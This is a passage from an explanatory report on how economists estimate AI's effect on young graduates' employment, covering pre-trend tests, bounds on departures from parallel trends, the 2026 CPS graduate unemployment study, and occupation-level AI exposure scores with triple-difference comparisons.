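Roth (2022), in *Pretest with Caution*, warns that tests for diverging trends before treatment may have low power. Keeping only the studies that pass can also worsen the remaining bias, because a study with diverging trends is more likely to pass if chance has hidden the divergence in the earlier data.

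Four summers of CPS data provide a very weak test of whether the gap between recent and older graduates was already growing. Suppose it had been growing by 0.3 points a year for reasons unrelated to AI. With the sample sizes assumed earlier, a test for a steady trend across the four summers would detect this only about 23 per cent of the time. But the trend would add 0.75 points to an estimate that compared 2026 with the average of those summers.

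*Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) simulated studies in which the treatment had no effect but the groups' trends differed by 0.10 standard deviations per period. Without any check on earlier trends, 72 per cent of the studies found a significant effect. Among those that passed the check, 25 per cent did, which is still five times the intended error rate.

Abadie and colleagues accept Roth's criticism but argue that researchers should usually run the test anyway. If 50 of 100 studies have diverging trends, and the test catches half of those and rejects almost none of the rest, about 75 studies pass, of which 25 are biased. The share of biased studies falls from a half to a third, so the average bias also falls as long as those 25 are, on average, less than 1.5 times as biased as the original 50. The argument depends on the test having reasonable power, which a comparison of a few summers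 lacks.

Running many separate tests causes the opposite problem. In a simulation based on their divorce data, Abadie and colleagues tested 14 earlier periods one at a time and rejected parallel trends in 43 per cent of the simulated studies where it held. One significant difference in a long series of earlier summers is therefore not a good reason to abandon a study.

A better test requires the researcher to show that any earlier difference in trends was negligible. *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) develops such tests, using the same principle as the equivalence tests in the previous section. Noisy data, which tend to pass the usual test, fail these. Kahn-Lang and Lang similarly propose asking whether the data can exclude a trend large enough to explain the whole result. In the invented event study, the gap grew by an average of 0.16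 points a year from 2022 to 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.6. The data therefore cannot exclude a trend of 0.4 points a year, which would account for the entire one-point rise above the four-summer average.

Even a precise test of earlier trends covers only the past. Kahn-Lang and Lang illustrate this with the average heights of boys and girls, which rise almost in parallel through much of childhood and then diverge at puberty. A researcher studying an event at that age would find parallel earlier trends and a large but false effect. Similarly, recent and older graduates could have moved together from 2022 to 2025 and then diverged in 2026 because campus recruitment collapsed for reasons unrelated to AI.

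Researchers sometimes respond to diverging trends by giving each group its own straight-line trend in the regression. This can badly bias the estimate if the treatment takes time to work. In an example by Kahn-Lang and Lang, the treatment has no effect for two periods, then raises the outcome by one unit and later by two. The ordinary difference-in-differences correctly gives an average effect of +1.0. Adding group trends changes the estimate to −0.5, because the regression counts the delayed effect as part of the treated group's trend. AI's effect on hiring may well grow as more firms adopt it, so adding group trends could bias studies of AI in the same way.

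### Bounding departures from parallel trends

Researchers can ask how far from parallel the trends would have to be to overturn the result, instead of deciding whether they were parallel. In Rambachan and Roth's 2023 method, the researcher finds the largest departure from parallel trends before the treatment and assumes that the departure afterwards was at most M times as large. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) calls this the leading version of their approach. Setting M to zero gives the ordinary estimate, and larger values allow for larger departures.

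In the invented event study, the gap between recent and older graduates changed by −0.2 points from 2022 to 2023, +1.0 points from 2023 to 2024 and −0.6 points from 2024 to 2025. The largest of these changes is 1.0 point, and the estimated effect in 2026, compared with 2025, is also 1.0 point.

| M | Largest departure allowed in 2026 | Possible effect of AI, before sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 1.0 |
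| 0.5 | 0.5 points | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.0 point | 0 to 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 points | −1.0 to 3.0 |

The conclusion that AI raised unemployment holds only if the departure in 2026 was smaller than the largest one in the previous three years, which is a demanding condition. *Beyond Pretrends* also allows researchers to use the average earlier departure instead of the largest. The average here is 0.6 points, so with M equal to 1 the range would be 0.4 to 1.6. A reader who thinks 2023 to 2024 was an anomaly might prefer that range, but the fact that it excludes zero is not a valid reason to choose it.

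These ranges can also be too narrow. *Trading Scope for Credibility in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) warns that the method fails when earlier departures were small but are a poor guide to the later one. If the gap between the two groups had changed by no more than 0.1 points a year from 2022 to 2025, setting M to 1 would give a range of 0.9 to 1.1. That would look very convincing, but a recession in 2026 could still have widened the gap by a point. The paper proposes that the researcher instead set a fixed limit on the departure, in points, without deriving it from the earlier data. A limit of 0.8 points, for example, would give a range of 0.2 to 1.8. The range is only as good as the limit, but readers can judge whether 0.8 points is enough to cover the effect of a weak job market on new graduates.

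## The study of graduates in summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, 7.3 per cent of recent graduates in the labour force were unemployed. Fairlie and Wu, of the University of California, Los Angeles, compared this rate with the rates for earlier summers, older graduates and young people without degrees. They found no statistically significant rise in any of these comparisons. They call their analysis descriptive and avoid strong claims about what AI caused.

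Payroll records show a worse picture for young workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) puts the gap in employment at 19 per cent. As TechSpot points out, both findings can be right if graduates find work elsewhere.

### Why summer, and why 2026

Fairlie and Wu expect AI to affect hiring first. Firms that need less labour may stop recruiting before they lay anyone off, which would hurt people looking for their first job after university before existing staff. New graduates also tend to start in junior posts, such as research analyst, programmer or administrative assistant, where much of the work is fairly standardised.

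Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, tested whether managers see standardised work as easier to give to AI. In mid-2026 they asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity. Some managers, chosen at random, read that the work was standardised and clearly structured. The others, who read that it required judgement and independent problem-solving, were 0.54 points less willing on a five-point scale to use AI instead of hiring an entry-level employee. Managers in the survey also expected AI to reduce their entry-level hiring over the next two years. These are expectations, and they come from Germany, but if American managers share them, much of AI's effect on entry-level hiring would come after summer 2026.

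Unemployment among young graduates rises in summer because most new graduates start looking for work at about the same time. In earlier years, their unemployment rate was highest in June, July and August, when it was nearly two percentage points above the rate for the rest of the year. Comparing summer 2026 with the preceding spring would therefore probably show a rise of about two points even if AI had no effect. Comparing the 7.3 per cent with the New York Fed's 5.6 per cent for the second quarter of 2026, which *The Capability Transfer* (2026) quotes, would also be a mistake, because the bank's series removes the summer rise and covers a wider group of graduates.

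The rate followed its usual course in summer 2026, rising in June and starting to fall in July and August. If the class of 2026 had found it unusually hard to get hired, the rate should have stayed high for longer. But each month's sample includes about 1,000 graduates, so the monthly rate has a standard error of about one percentage point, and a somewhat slower fall would be hard to see.

The case for studying 2026 graduates depends on AI having become useful at work only recently. Fairlie and Wu quote the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who said that until December 2025 AI was not good enough to do the jobs firms were cutting. If he is right, the class of 2026 was the first to graduate after the change. According to TechSpot, the economists also noted that more companies report using AI to automate employees' tasks and that spending on AI per worker has risen.

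Employers may have made many of their decisions about summer 2026 before then, though. *The Capability Transfer* cites surveys by the National Association of Colleges and Employers about plans to hire from the class of 2026. The median employer planned to cut hiring by 2.4 per cent in the autumn survey, but to increase it by 5.6 per cent by spring. The improvement fits Fairlie and Wu's results. The autumn survey also shows how early employers start planning. A firm that signed its 2026 recruits in autumn 2025 could not have taken account of the AI agents that, according to Dominski and colleagues, came into wide use in January 2026. It could first respond when it recruited the class of 2027.

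### The choice of earlier summer

Larry Fink, chief executive of the investment company BlackRock, had worried that the graduates of 2026 could face their highest unemployment rate in years. The measured rate was lower than the 7.8 per cent TechSpot gives for summer 2024 but higher than the 6.3 per cent it gives for summer 2022, so whether unemployment rose or fell depends on the base year.

The table below adds approximate confidence intervals, which are not Fairlie and Wu's. They are based on 3,000 person-months each summer and a design effect of 1.5, as assumed in *Sample size and the smallest change a summer of data can detect*. The last two rows show the two extremes if the rates for 2023 and 2025 lay between those for 2022 and 2024.

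| Summer 2026 compared with | Earlier rate | Change | Approximate 95% interval, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6.3% | +1.0 | −0.6 to +2.6 |
| 2024 | 7.8% | −0.5 | −2.1 to +1.1 |
| Average of 2022 to 2025, if 2023 and 2025 matched 2022 | 6.7% | +0.6 | −0.6 to +1.9 |
| Average of 2022 to 2025, if 2023 and 2025 matched 2024 | 7.4% | −0.1 | −1.4 to +1.2 |

The true rise since 2022 could be as large as 2.6 points, or about 90,000 more graduates out of work. The interval for the change since 2024 excludes any rise above 1.1 points.

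Neither 2022 nor 2024 is a good base on its own. *Measuring Grad Unemployment Properly* describes 2022 and 2023 as exceptionally good years for the US labour market, so part of the rise since 2022 is probably the end of a boom. (Even in those years, 22-year-olds with a degree had higher unemployment than those without one, because more of them needed a new job.) The 2024 rate may be high partly by chance. It is 1.5 percentage points above the 2022 rate, a difference of about 1.9 standard errors, which is just short of statistical significance.

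Fairlie and Wu's comparison with all four earlier summers is less sensitive to one odd year. At either extreme in the table, it rules out a two-point rise but not a one-point rise. But allowing for half a point of ordinary variation between summers raises the upper limit to between 1.6 and 2.3 points, so the data may no longer rule out a two-point effect.

TechSpot also reported that the 2026 rate was within the range of the previous four years, but sampling error could produce this result even if AI had raised the rate. If the true rate was the same in all four earlier summers and AI then added one percentage point in 2026, the survey would still measure a higher rate in at least one of the earlier summers than in 2026 about 27 per cent of the time.

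The study is much less able to detect an effect on the class of 2026 alone. If that class makes up a quarter of the group and AI affected nobody else, a comparison with the four earlier summers would miss a five-percentage-point rise in the class's unemployment rate about half the time.

### Graduates who were not looking for work

Fairlie and Wu repeated their analysis with the sidelined unemployed included, in case AI had led graduates to stop looking for work. Including them raises the rate by nearly two percentage points, which would make it roughly 9 per cent in summer 2026. They again found no statistically significant rise.

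A rate of 9 per cent implies about 20 sidelined graduates for every 1,000 in the labour force, so the survey probably reaches only about 20 of them a month. Their number would have to grow by about half for a comparison with the four earlier summers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase. The result is therefore reasonable evidence that graduates did not give up looking for work in very large numbers. But the survey would probably have missed an increase of a fifth, or about 15,000 people.

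Even the wider rate leaves some people out. A graduate might fail to find work in June, accept a place on a master's course and tell the interviewer in July that she does not want a job. She is not yet enrolled, so she belongs to Fairlie and Wu's group, but neither of their rates includes her. EIG's *AI and Young-adult Jobs*, an essay from the think tank the Economic Innovation Group, argues for using the share of all 22- to 25-year-olds who have a job, whether or not the others are looking for one. That share would fall because of her, but it would also fall if more graduates chose to travel for a year, so it works best alongside the unemployment rate.

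In the second quarter of 2026, 42 per cent of employed recent graduates were in jobs that do not require a degree, according to New York Fed figures quoted in *The Capability Transfer*. The share had been about 41 per cent earlier in the year, so there was no sudden move into such jobs by June, at least among the wider group of graduates in the bank's figures.

### Older graduates and young people without degrees

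Fairlie and Wu compared recent graduates with graduates aged 30 to 49 and with people of the same age as the recent graduates but without a degree. They found no statistically significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment relative to either group, using both difference-in-differences and event-study models.

With the sample sizes assumed earlier, comparing summer 2026 with the average of the four previous summers would give a standard error of about 0.7 points for recent graduates relative to older graduates, and 0.9 points relative to young people without degrees. Relative rises of up to 1.3 points in the first comparison and 1.8 in the second would not be statistically significant. For estimates just below those thresholds, the upper end of the confidence interval would be about 2.6 and 3.6 points.

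The estimate comparing recent graduates with older ones was probably well below its threshold. Older graduates' unemployment rate usually changes little from one summer to the next, so the change in the gap between the two groups should be close to the change in the recent graduates' rate. If the recent graduates' rates for 2023 and 2025 lay between those for 2022 and 2024, their rate was at most 0.6 percentage points above its four-summer average.

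The choice of base year also affects these comparisons. Recent graduates' unemployment rate fell by 0.5 percentage points between 2024 and 2026, so it could have risen relative to older graduates' rate only if the older group's rate fell by more than 0.5 points, which would be a large fall from 2 or 3 per cent. Between 2022 and 2026, recent graduates' rate rose by 1.0 point, so it rose relative to older graduates' rate unless the older group's rate rose by at least as much. An event study would therefore probably give a positive estimate for 2026 if its base year were 2022, and a negative one if it were 2024.

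Fox (2026), in *College grads struggle to find jobs. Non-grads are giving up*, describes non-graduates who have stopped looking for work. This biases the comparison with young people without degrees by making graduates look worse, as in Waldron's figures. Fairlie and Wu found no significant relative rise despite this bias, which makes their result more convincing.

A recovery in hiring could instead hide harm from AI, because it lowers unemployment more among recent graduates than among older ones. The Daily Upside's *Don't Blame AI for College-Grad Unemployment* (2026) reported that US job openings rose by 731,000 in April, to their highest level in almost two years, just before the class of 2026 finished university. Young people without degrees also benefit from more hiring, so they are a better comparison group than older graduates for this problem, though the estimate is noisier.

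Fairlie and Wu's descriptive analysis shows that graduate unemployment did not jump in summer 2026. To conclude that AI had no effect, a reader must also assume that unemployment would not have fallen without AI.

### Occupations and remote work

Fairlie and Wu also tested whether unemployment rose more in 2026 in occupations with greater AI exposure, or in occupations where people can work remotely. A simple model of this kind is:

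Y = α + λE + μR + ζP + γEP + δRP + ε

As in the earlier regression, Y measures unemployment and P marks summer 2026. E is the AI exposure of the person's occupation and R is its scope for remote work, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The coefficient γ is the extra rise in unemployment in 2026 associated with greater exposure. If γ were 2, unemployment would have risen by one point more in an occupation with an exposure of 0.8 than in one with an exposure of 0.3. The coefficient δ is the equivalent for remote work. Fairlie and Wu report some evidence of a positive relationship with remote work, but no clear relationship with AI exposure.

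These estimates leave out graduates who have never had a job and so have no recorded occupation. Other unemployed graduates are classified by the occupation of their last job, which may be unrelated to the work they are looking for. The next table shows 1,500 hypothetical graduates. Employers leave 40 analyst posts unfilled because of AI, and the 40 graduates who would have taken them are unemployed. Of these, 4 last worked as analysts, 20 last worked in cafés and 16 have never worked.

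| | Analysts | Café workers | Never worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed, without AI | 940 | 460 | 0 |
| Unemployed, without AI | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Unemployment rate, without AI | 6.0% | 8.0% | – |
| Employed, with AI | 900 | 460 | 0 |
| Unemployed, with AI | 64 | 60 | 16 |
| Unemployment rate, with AI | 6.6% | 11.5% | – |

All the lost jobs are analysts' jobs, but the unemployment rate rises by 0.6 points among analysts and 3.5 points among café workers. A regression on these data would give a negative γ, as if exposure to AI had protected graduates. So the lack of a relationship with AI exposure is very weak evidence about the people Fairlie and Wu care about most. The comparisons of whole groups do not have this problem, because they include everyone in the labour force, whatever their last job was.

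The remote-work result has the same weakness, and the effect of remote work is also hard to separate from that of AI. Lambert and Schindler, whose 2026 study Rost and Stephany cite, found that the occupations most exposed to AI tend to be ones that people can do from home. When a model includes two scores, a correlation of r between them multiplies the variance of each coefficient by 1/(1 − r²). A correlation of 0.8 makes standard errors about two-thirds larger than they would be if the scores were uncorrelated. The errors in the two coefficients also tend to go in opposite directions, so a sample that overstates the effect of remote work will probably understate that of AI.

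There are good reasons to think remote work matters. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research by Emanuel and colleagues showing that it makes junior staff more costly to train, and The Daily Upside reported that the New York Fed considers it a driving force behind the rise in young graduates' unemployment. But remote work was already common in 2022, so it does not by itself explain the additional rise that Fairlie and Wu estimate for summer 2026. Employers may have become less willing to bear the training costs, or the estimate may partly reflect AI, since most work that people can do from home is done on a computer. Chance is also a real possibility, since there is only "some evidence" of a relationship.

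### A further test in autumn

The unemployment rate of recent graduates normally falls by nearly two percentage points after the summer. If AI had made it harder for the class of 2026 to find work, more of them than usual would still have been looking in the autumn, and the rate would have fallen less. Autumn figures can therefore provide another test of Fairlie and Wu's conclusion, after graduates have had longer to search.

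Because October 2025 is missing, a researcher could use only September and November in every year, leaving about 2,000 person-months each autumn. With an unemployment rate of 5.5 per cent and the same design effect, a comparison with the four previous autumns could detect a rise of about 2.0 points. This is close to the 1.8 points for summer, despite the fewer interviews, because a lower unemployment rate makes the estimate less noisy. The wider job market would not easily explain a rise of that size, since Berger reported that national unemployment fell to 4.03 per cent in November 2026.

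## Comparing occupations by their exposure to AI

If AI is doing work that employers used to give to junior staff, young people should have lost the most ground in the occupations whose work AI does best. Two CPS studies published in November 2026 found that the number of young workers in highly exposed occupations had fallen relative to the number in other occupations. However, unemployment has not clearly risen among young people who used to work in the exposed occupations. It is uncertain how much of the decline was among graduates. Young workers also lost ground in exposed industries around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, long before generative AI.

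### From tasks to a score

Most exposure scores start from O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in nearly 900 occupations. People or language models rate how much AI could help with each task, and researchers average the ratings for each occupation.

In a widely used measure by Eloundou and colleagues, a task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes. It scores 0.5 if halving the time would require extra software built on the model, and 0 otherwise. Suppose an occupation has ten equally important tasks, of which four score 1, three score 0.5 and three score 0. Its exposure is the average score, 5.5 divided by 10, or 0.55.

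Other scores use different evidence. *AI and Jobs*, a study by Eckhardt and Goldschlag for the Economic Innovation Group, compares five scores from four research papers. One score is based on a survey that asked about 2,000 online gig workers how applications of AI relate to the abilities that jobs require. Another measures how much the wording of AI patents overlaps with job descriptions. A high score does not necessarily mean that AI will replace workers, because AI could also make them more productive and therefore more valuable.

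Dominski and colleagues wanted a score that would change as AI improved. They split O*NET's 19,281 tasks into 99,157 subtasks and had three language models rate each one at four stages of AI capability: machine learning before generative AI, chatbots, reasoning models and agents. A task's score at each stage is:

E = (A + B + (100 − C)) / 3

A is the percentage of the task's time that AI could save, and B is the percentage of the task that AI could complete without a person. C is the percentage of the task on which people keep an advantage, for example because the work requires physical presence or legal authority. Suppose AI could save 60 per cent of the time it takes to prepare a tax return and complete 45 per cent of the work alone, while people kept an advantage on 30 per cent. The score would be (60 + 45 + (100 − 30)) / 3, or about 58.

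The average occupation's exposure score rises from about 12 before chatbots to 45 with agents. The score rises by 65 points for computer programmers and 9 points for dishwashers. Dominski and colleagues relate employment to this rise rather than to the level of exposure, because the level also reflects lasting features of desk work that are associated with higher education and pay.

### Capability and observed use

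These scores measure what AI could do, but people may not yet use it that way. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, therefore built a score from its own usage data. Its economists Massenkoff and McCrory counted a task only if a language model could in theory speed it up and the task appeared often enough in work-related use of Claude. Tasks that Claude carried out automatically received full weight, and those in which it assisted a person received half. Language models could speed up 94 per cent of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, according to Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, but observed use covered 33 per cent.

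Observed use is closer to what has changed in workplaces, but one company's data miss the use of other companies' models. Use also depends on decisions by the employers whose hiring the researcher is studying. A firm short of money might stop recruiting and tell its remaining staff to rely on AI. Heavy AI use would then coincide with fewer jobs even though AI had not caused the cut. A capability score avoids this problem because it depends on the technology and the tasks, but it may rate an occupation as highly exposed when hardly anyone in it uses AI.

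Dominski and colleagues compared their score with a survey in which workers in 141 occupations reported whether they used generative AI at work. The rise in exposure had a correlation of 0.71 with use, so it explains about half of the variation in use between occupations. Eloundou and colleagues' older score had a similar correlation with use, 0.73.

### Matching scores to the survey's occupations

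O*NET follows the Standard Occupational Classification, which has 867 detailed occupations, while the CPS uses about 500 broader Census codes. Researchers therefore have to combine several exposure scores into one for many Census codes. The Census codes also changed in 2020, so any study that spans that year needs a second conversion.

These conversions can affect the results. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) averaged the scores of the detailed occupations within each Census code, weighting each by its employment. When a detailed occupation had no employment figure, they at first filled in a typical value, but later they dropped the occupation from the average. This change affected Census codes that covered only 4 per cent of employment, but it shrank their main estimate by a fifth, from −0.158 to −0.127.

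### Unemployed people without an occupation

The CPS classifies unemployed people by the last job they held, so a graduate who has never worked has no occupation and no exposure score. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table A-13. Employed and unemployed people by occupation, not seasonally adjusted* (2026), the occupational groups for March 2026 add up to 6.70 million unemployed people, out of a total of 7.34 million. The other 642,000 had never worked or had last served in the armed forces. The Bureau counted 610,000 unemployed people with no work experience that month, including 118,000 aged 20 to 24.

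In 2025, people who had never worked, and so had no occupation to record, made up 10.5 per cent of the unemployed, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployed people by occupation, industry, and duration of unemployment*. Eckhardt and Goldschlag regard the missing occupations as negligible for their study, because fewer than 1 per cent of workers aged 22 to 27 had never had a job. But they could still be a large share of the unemployed in that age group. If 7 per cent of a group is unemployed and 1 per cent has never worked, one in seven of its unemployed members has no occupation.

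The survey counts other graduates under a job they held as students, like the café workers in *The study of graduates in summer 2026*. An occupation's unemployment rate can therefore show whether people who worked in it have lost their jobs, but not whether it has stopped hiring newcomers.

Researchers can avoid this problem by counting the people employed in each occupation. Everyone with a job has an occupation, so if employers stop hiring junior analysts, the number of young analysts falls. The count does not show whether the people who were not hired are unemployed, at university or working elsewhere.

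### Unemployment in the most exposed occupations

Anthropic's economists chose unemployment as their main outcome because it is the most direct measure of harm. The gap in unemployment between the most exposed quarter of workers and those with no measured exposure had changed little since ChatGPT's release, and the change was not statistically significant.

As *Sample size and the smallest change a summer of data can detect* explained, this comparison could detect a relative rise in unemployment of about 1 percentage point. The company calculated that, in the extreme case where every worker in the most exposed 10 per cent lost their job, unemployment in the exposed quarter would rise from 3 to 43 per cent. A fall in graduate hiring is much harder to detect. If one in 15 people in the exposed group were aged 22 to 25, their unemployment rate would have to rise by 15 points to raise the group's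 rate by 1 point.

The two groups are also very different. Before ChatGPT's release, exposed workers earned 47 per cent more than unexposed workers, and 17.4 per cent of exposed workers had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5 per cent of the unexposed. The pandemic raised unemployment much more among the unexposed, many of whom work in person. An economic slowdown could therefore affect the two groups differently and create or hide a gap between them.

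Anthropic found that unemployment was also flat among young workers in exposed occupations. Slower hiring may not show up as unemployment, so the company also looked at job-finding rates, which *Tracking moves into and out of work* covers.

Earlier studies had reached similar conclusions. Eckhardt and Goldschlag found that, between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.94 points in the least exposed fifth. They found no significant relative rise in unemployment among exposed workers using three of their five exposure scores, and a relative rise of 0.2 to 0.3 points using the other two. Dominski and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chandar, who found that, within the most exposed quarter of occupations, employment grew in those with many graduates, such as software development, and fell in those with few, such as customer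 service, so an average across exposed occupations can hide both changes.

### Fewer young workers in exposed occupations

Dominski and colleagues grouped CPS interviews into occupation-quarter cells, one for each of 451 occupations in each quarter. Their main comparison is between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026:

ΔY = βΔE + γX + δ + ε

ΔY is the three-year change in an outcome, such as the number of young workers in the occupation. ΔE is the rise in the occupation's exposure from the stage before chatbots to the agent stage, in standard deviations. X describes the age, sex, race, education and region of the occupation's workforce at the start, and δ covers anything that affected all occupations equally. β is the difference in ΔY between two occupations with similar workforces when exposure rose one standard deviation more in one than the other. One standard deviation is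 about 12 points, roughly the gap in exposure between the average office job and the average computer job.

The table gives β for the number of people employed. The estimates are in log points, which are close to percentages for changes of this size.

| Group | Change in employment per standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | −1.9 | −4.7 to +1.0 |
| Under 30 | −8.2 | −12.0 to −4.4 |
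| Under 30, no degree | −9.8 | −14.9 to −4.7 |
| Under 30, graduates | −2.9 | −9.7 to +3.9 |
| Aged 30 to 49, graduates | +4.5 | +0.3 to +8.7 |

The lack of a significant change in total employment is consistent with the fall among the young. Workers under 30 make up about a quarter of employment in exposed occupations, so an 8 per cent fall among them would reduce the total by about 2 per cent. The estimate for all workers has a standard error of 1.45 points, so it could reliably detect only a fall of about 4 per cent or more.

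Dominski and colleagues conclude that the decline is concentrated among young people without degrees. The evidence that young graduates avoided it is weak, because the estimate for them is too imprecise to rule out a fall of almost 10 per cent. The estimates for the two groups differ by 6.9 points. If their errors are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 4.3 points, so the difference is not statistically significant.

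Graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time jobs in the same occupations, and their weekly hours rose. Employers may have replaced junior workers with a smaller number of experienced ones, or experienced workers may have moved into these occupations for other reasons.

Unemployment among workers under 30 changed by −0.04 percentage points per standard deviation of exposure, with an interval from −0.6 to +0.5. The survey classifies people who lose a job by the occupation they held, so layoffs would have raised this rate. The researchers infer that employers hired fewer young people rather than laying off those they had. Among graduates of all ages, though, unemployment rose by a statistically significant 0.55 points per standard deviation, and the rise was similar in each age group. Some graduates who had worked in exposed occupations were therefore finding it harder to stay in work, even as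 those occupations employed more graduates aged 30 to 49.

### Which occupations lost young workers

Office and administrative occupations account for 42 per cent of the estimated decline among workers under 30, although they employ only 13 per cent of young workers. Customer service representatives alone account for about a quarter. Computer and mathematical workers, including the software developers who have attracted most of the public attention, account for only 2 per cent.

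Part of the estimate comes from occupations that AI hardly affects. Suppose the number of young people in customer service falls by 5 per cent while the number in nursing rises by 5 per cent. Half of the 10-point difference comes from nursing, so growth in healthcare jobs can be mistaken for harm from AI. In the actual data, occupations whose exposure rose less than average account for about two-fifths of the estimate for workers under 30.

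Healthcare cannot explain the whole fall, because the fall also appears when the researchers compare occupations within the same broad group, such as one office job with another. In that comparison, the estimated fall among workers under 30 is 9.7 per cent per standard deviation of exposure. When the researchers replaced their exposure score with the one by Eloundou and colleagues, the estimated fall was 10.3 log points. The language model GPT-4 produced those ratings in March 2023, so later losses of young workers could not have influenced them.

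The timing is a greater concern. The estimate was a statistically insignificant −3.2 log points for the three years ending in the last quarter of 2025, and −8.2 for the three years ending in the first quarter of 2026. A sudden loss of jobs when agents came into wide use would produce such a jump, but so would sampling error. The main estimate depends on only two quarters of 2026, and many households answered the survey in both. A separate model that uses every quarter since the start of 2023 gives a fall of about 5 per cent.

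The placebo comparison, which ends before ChatGPT's release, shows a fall of only 0.7 log points among workers under 30, with a standard error of 2.1. Exposed occupations were therefore probably not losing young workers on this scale before the release. Dominski and colleagues still do not claim that their estimates identify the effect of AI.

### Meng and Chen's triple difference

Meng and Chen compared people aged 22 to 25 with people aged 30 to 49, and the most exposed fifth of occupations with the rest. Their measure is:

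R = (ln young exposed − ln young other) − (ln older exposed − ln older other)

Each term is the natural logarithm of the number of people employed. The triple difference is the change in R over time.

Meng and Chen measured the change from January–October 2022 to July 2025–September 2026:

| | Exposed occupations | Other occupations | Exposed minus other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 22 to 25 | +0.002 | +0.079 | −0.077 |
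| Ages 30 to 49 | +0.086 | +0.036 | +0.050 |

The triple difference is −0.077 − 0.050 = −0.127. Young employment in exposed occupations was therefore about 12 per cent lower than would be expected from the changes in the other three groups. The number of young workers in exposed occupations stayed level while the numbers in the other three groups grew.

In Dominski and colleagues' data, by contrast, the number of workers under 30 fell by an average of 9 log points in the most exposed quarter of occupations. The two studies use different ages, starting dates and exposure scores, which may explain the disagreement. In both, young workers fared worse than others. But both use the CPS, with many of the same respondents, so neither result independently confirms the other.

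Meng and Chen's estimate has a standard error of 0.056, so the smallest change they could detect with 80 per cent power is about 0.16. Their result of −0.127 is statistically significant, but the test is fairly weak and the result may well overstate the true change. For November 2022 to June 2025, their estimate was −0.018, and they calculated that the smallest change they could have detected was 0.113, so they would usually have missed a fall of 5 per cent.

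The result also depends on the choice of exposure score. It uses the score from Eloundou and colleagues. The estimate is −0.076 with Anthropic's observed-use score and −0.073 with a third score, and neither is statistically significant.

The decline was largest among the youngest workers. Relative to people aged 35 to 49, it was 0.129 for ages 22 to 25, 0.084 for ages 26 to 29, and almost zero for ages 30 to 34. Cuts in entry-level hiring would produce this pattern. For graduates only, the main estimate was −0.122, almost the same as for everyone, but its standard error was 0.083. This estimate does not support the idea that graduates were spared, but it is too imprecise to rule that out.

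Meng and Chen found no relative rise in young people's unemployment in exposed occupations either. The estimate was 0.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.7, so a rise of more than a point is still possible.

### National totals and small cells

Meng and Chen repeated the CPS analysis with a separate cell for each combination of occupation, state, month and age, weighting every cell equally. The estimate shrank from −0.127 to −0.020 and was no longer statistically significant. They say the two calculations answer different questions, and that the size of the CPS result depends on how researchers combine the data.

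One reason for the difference is that the national total gives large occupations more weight. If most of the losses were in a few large occupations such as customer service, they would strongly affect the total. The cell calculation gives customer service in California no more weight than technical writing in Wyoming.

Another likely reason is that most cells have no young workers. *Sample size and the smallest change a summer of data can detect* estimates that the survey reaches roughly 5,000 people aged 22 to 25 a month. About 72 per cent of that age group has a job, which leaves about 3,600 young workers spread over some 25,000 combinations of occupation and state. Even if each worker was in a different cell, six out of seven cells would have none.

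The calculation uses logarithms, and zero has no logarithm, so it drops empty cells and misses declines in employment that empty small cells. Suppose ten states each have one young customer service representative in the sample, representing 3,500 people, and later only eight states do. The national total has fallen by 20 per cent, but the average in the remaining cells is still 3,500, so the calculation shows no change.

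The estimate of −0.020 is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened nationally. Meng and Chen ran the same check on a Census Bureau dataset compiled from employers' records, whose cells contain far more workers. In that dataset, the two methods gave almost the same estimate, −0.162 for cells and −0.156 for totals. *Checking the survey against payroll and administrative records* covers such records in more detail.

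### The same pattern in earlier recessions

Meng and Chen used the employers' records to check whether the same pattern appeared before generative AI existed. The records include each worker's industry but not occupation, so the exposed group is made up of industries that employ many people in exposed occupations. The young workers are aged 22 to 24 and the older ones 35 to 44. The table shows changes in the logarithm of employment in 21 states.

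| | Around the 2001 recession | Around the 2008–09 recession | Late 2021–2022 to end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −0.108 | −0.259 | −0.143 |
| Young, other industries | +0.062 | −0.090 | +0.082 |
| Older, exposed industries | −0.068 | −0.077 | +0.023 |
| Older, other industries | −0.065 | −0.101 | +0.069 |
| Triple difference | −0.168 | −0.193 | −0.178 |

The three triple differences are almost the same. Young workers in exposed industries also fared badly around both earlier recessions, before employers could have replaced them with chatbots. The triple difference alone therefore cannot show that AI is the cause. Employers in these industries may cut junior hiring first whenever they want to save money.

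The latest decline did not coincide with a recession, so someone could still argue that AI caused it. Meng and Chen calculated the same triple difference for 30 three-year periods between 2004 and 2019 that avoided the 2008–09 recession. The middle 95 per cent of the results ranged from −0.084 to +0.083, so −0.178 is unusual outside a recession. Older workers' employment in exposed industries also fell around both earlier recessions, but not in the latest period. Both findings are consistent with AI replacing junior staff, but also with the recent hiring slowdown, in which firms kept their existing staff and recruited few new ones.

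Meng and Chen also tested whether AI exposure was what the affected industries had in common. They randomly shuffled the exposure labels among industries 999 times and recalculated the result each time. Only one shuffle gave a triple difference as large as the real one. When they shuffled labels only within broad sectors, 12 per cent of the shuffles did. The estimate therefore cannot clearly separate AI exposure from other changes that affected whole sectors.

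The CPS result also depends on trends having been almost parallel. Using the bounding method from *Choosing treated and comparison groups*, Meng and Chen could conclude that young workers lost ground only if any departure from parallel trends was at most 0.07 times as large as the biggest earlier one (M ≤ 0.07).

### Remote work as a rival explanation

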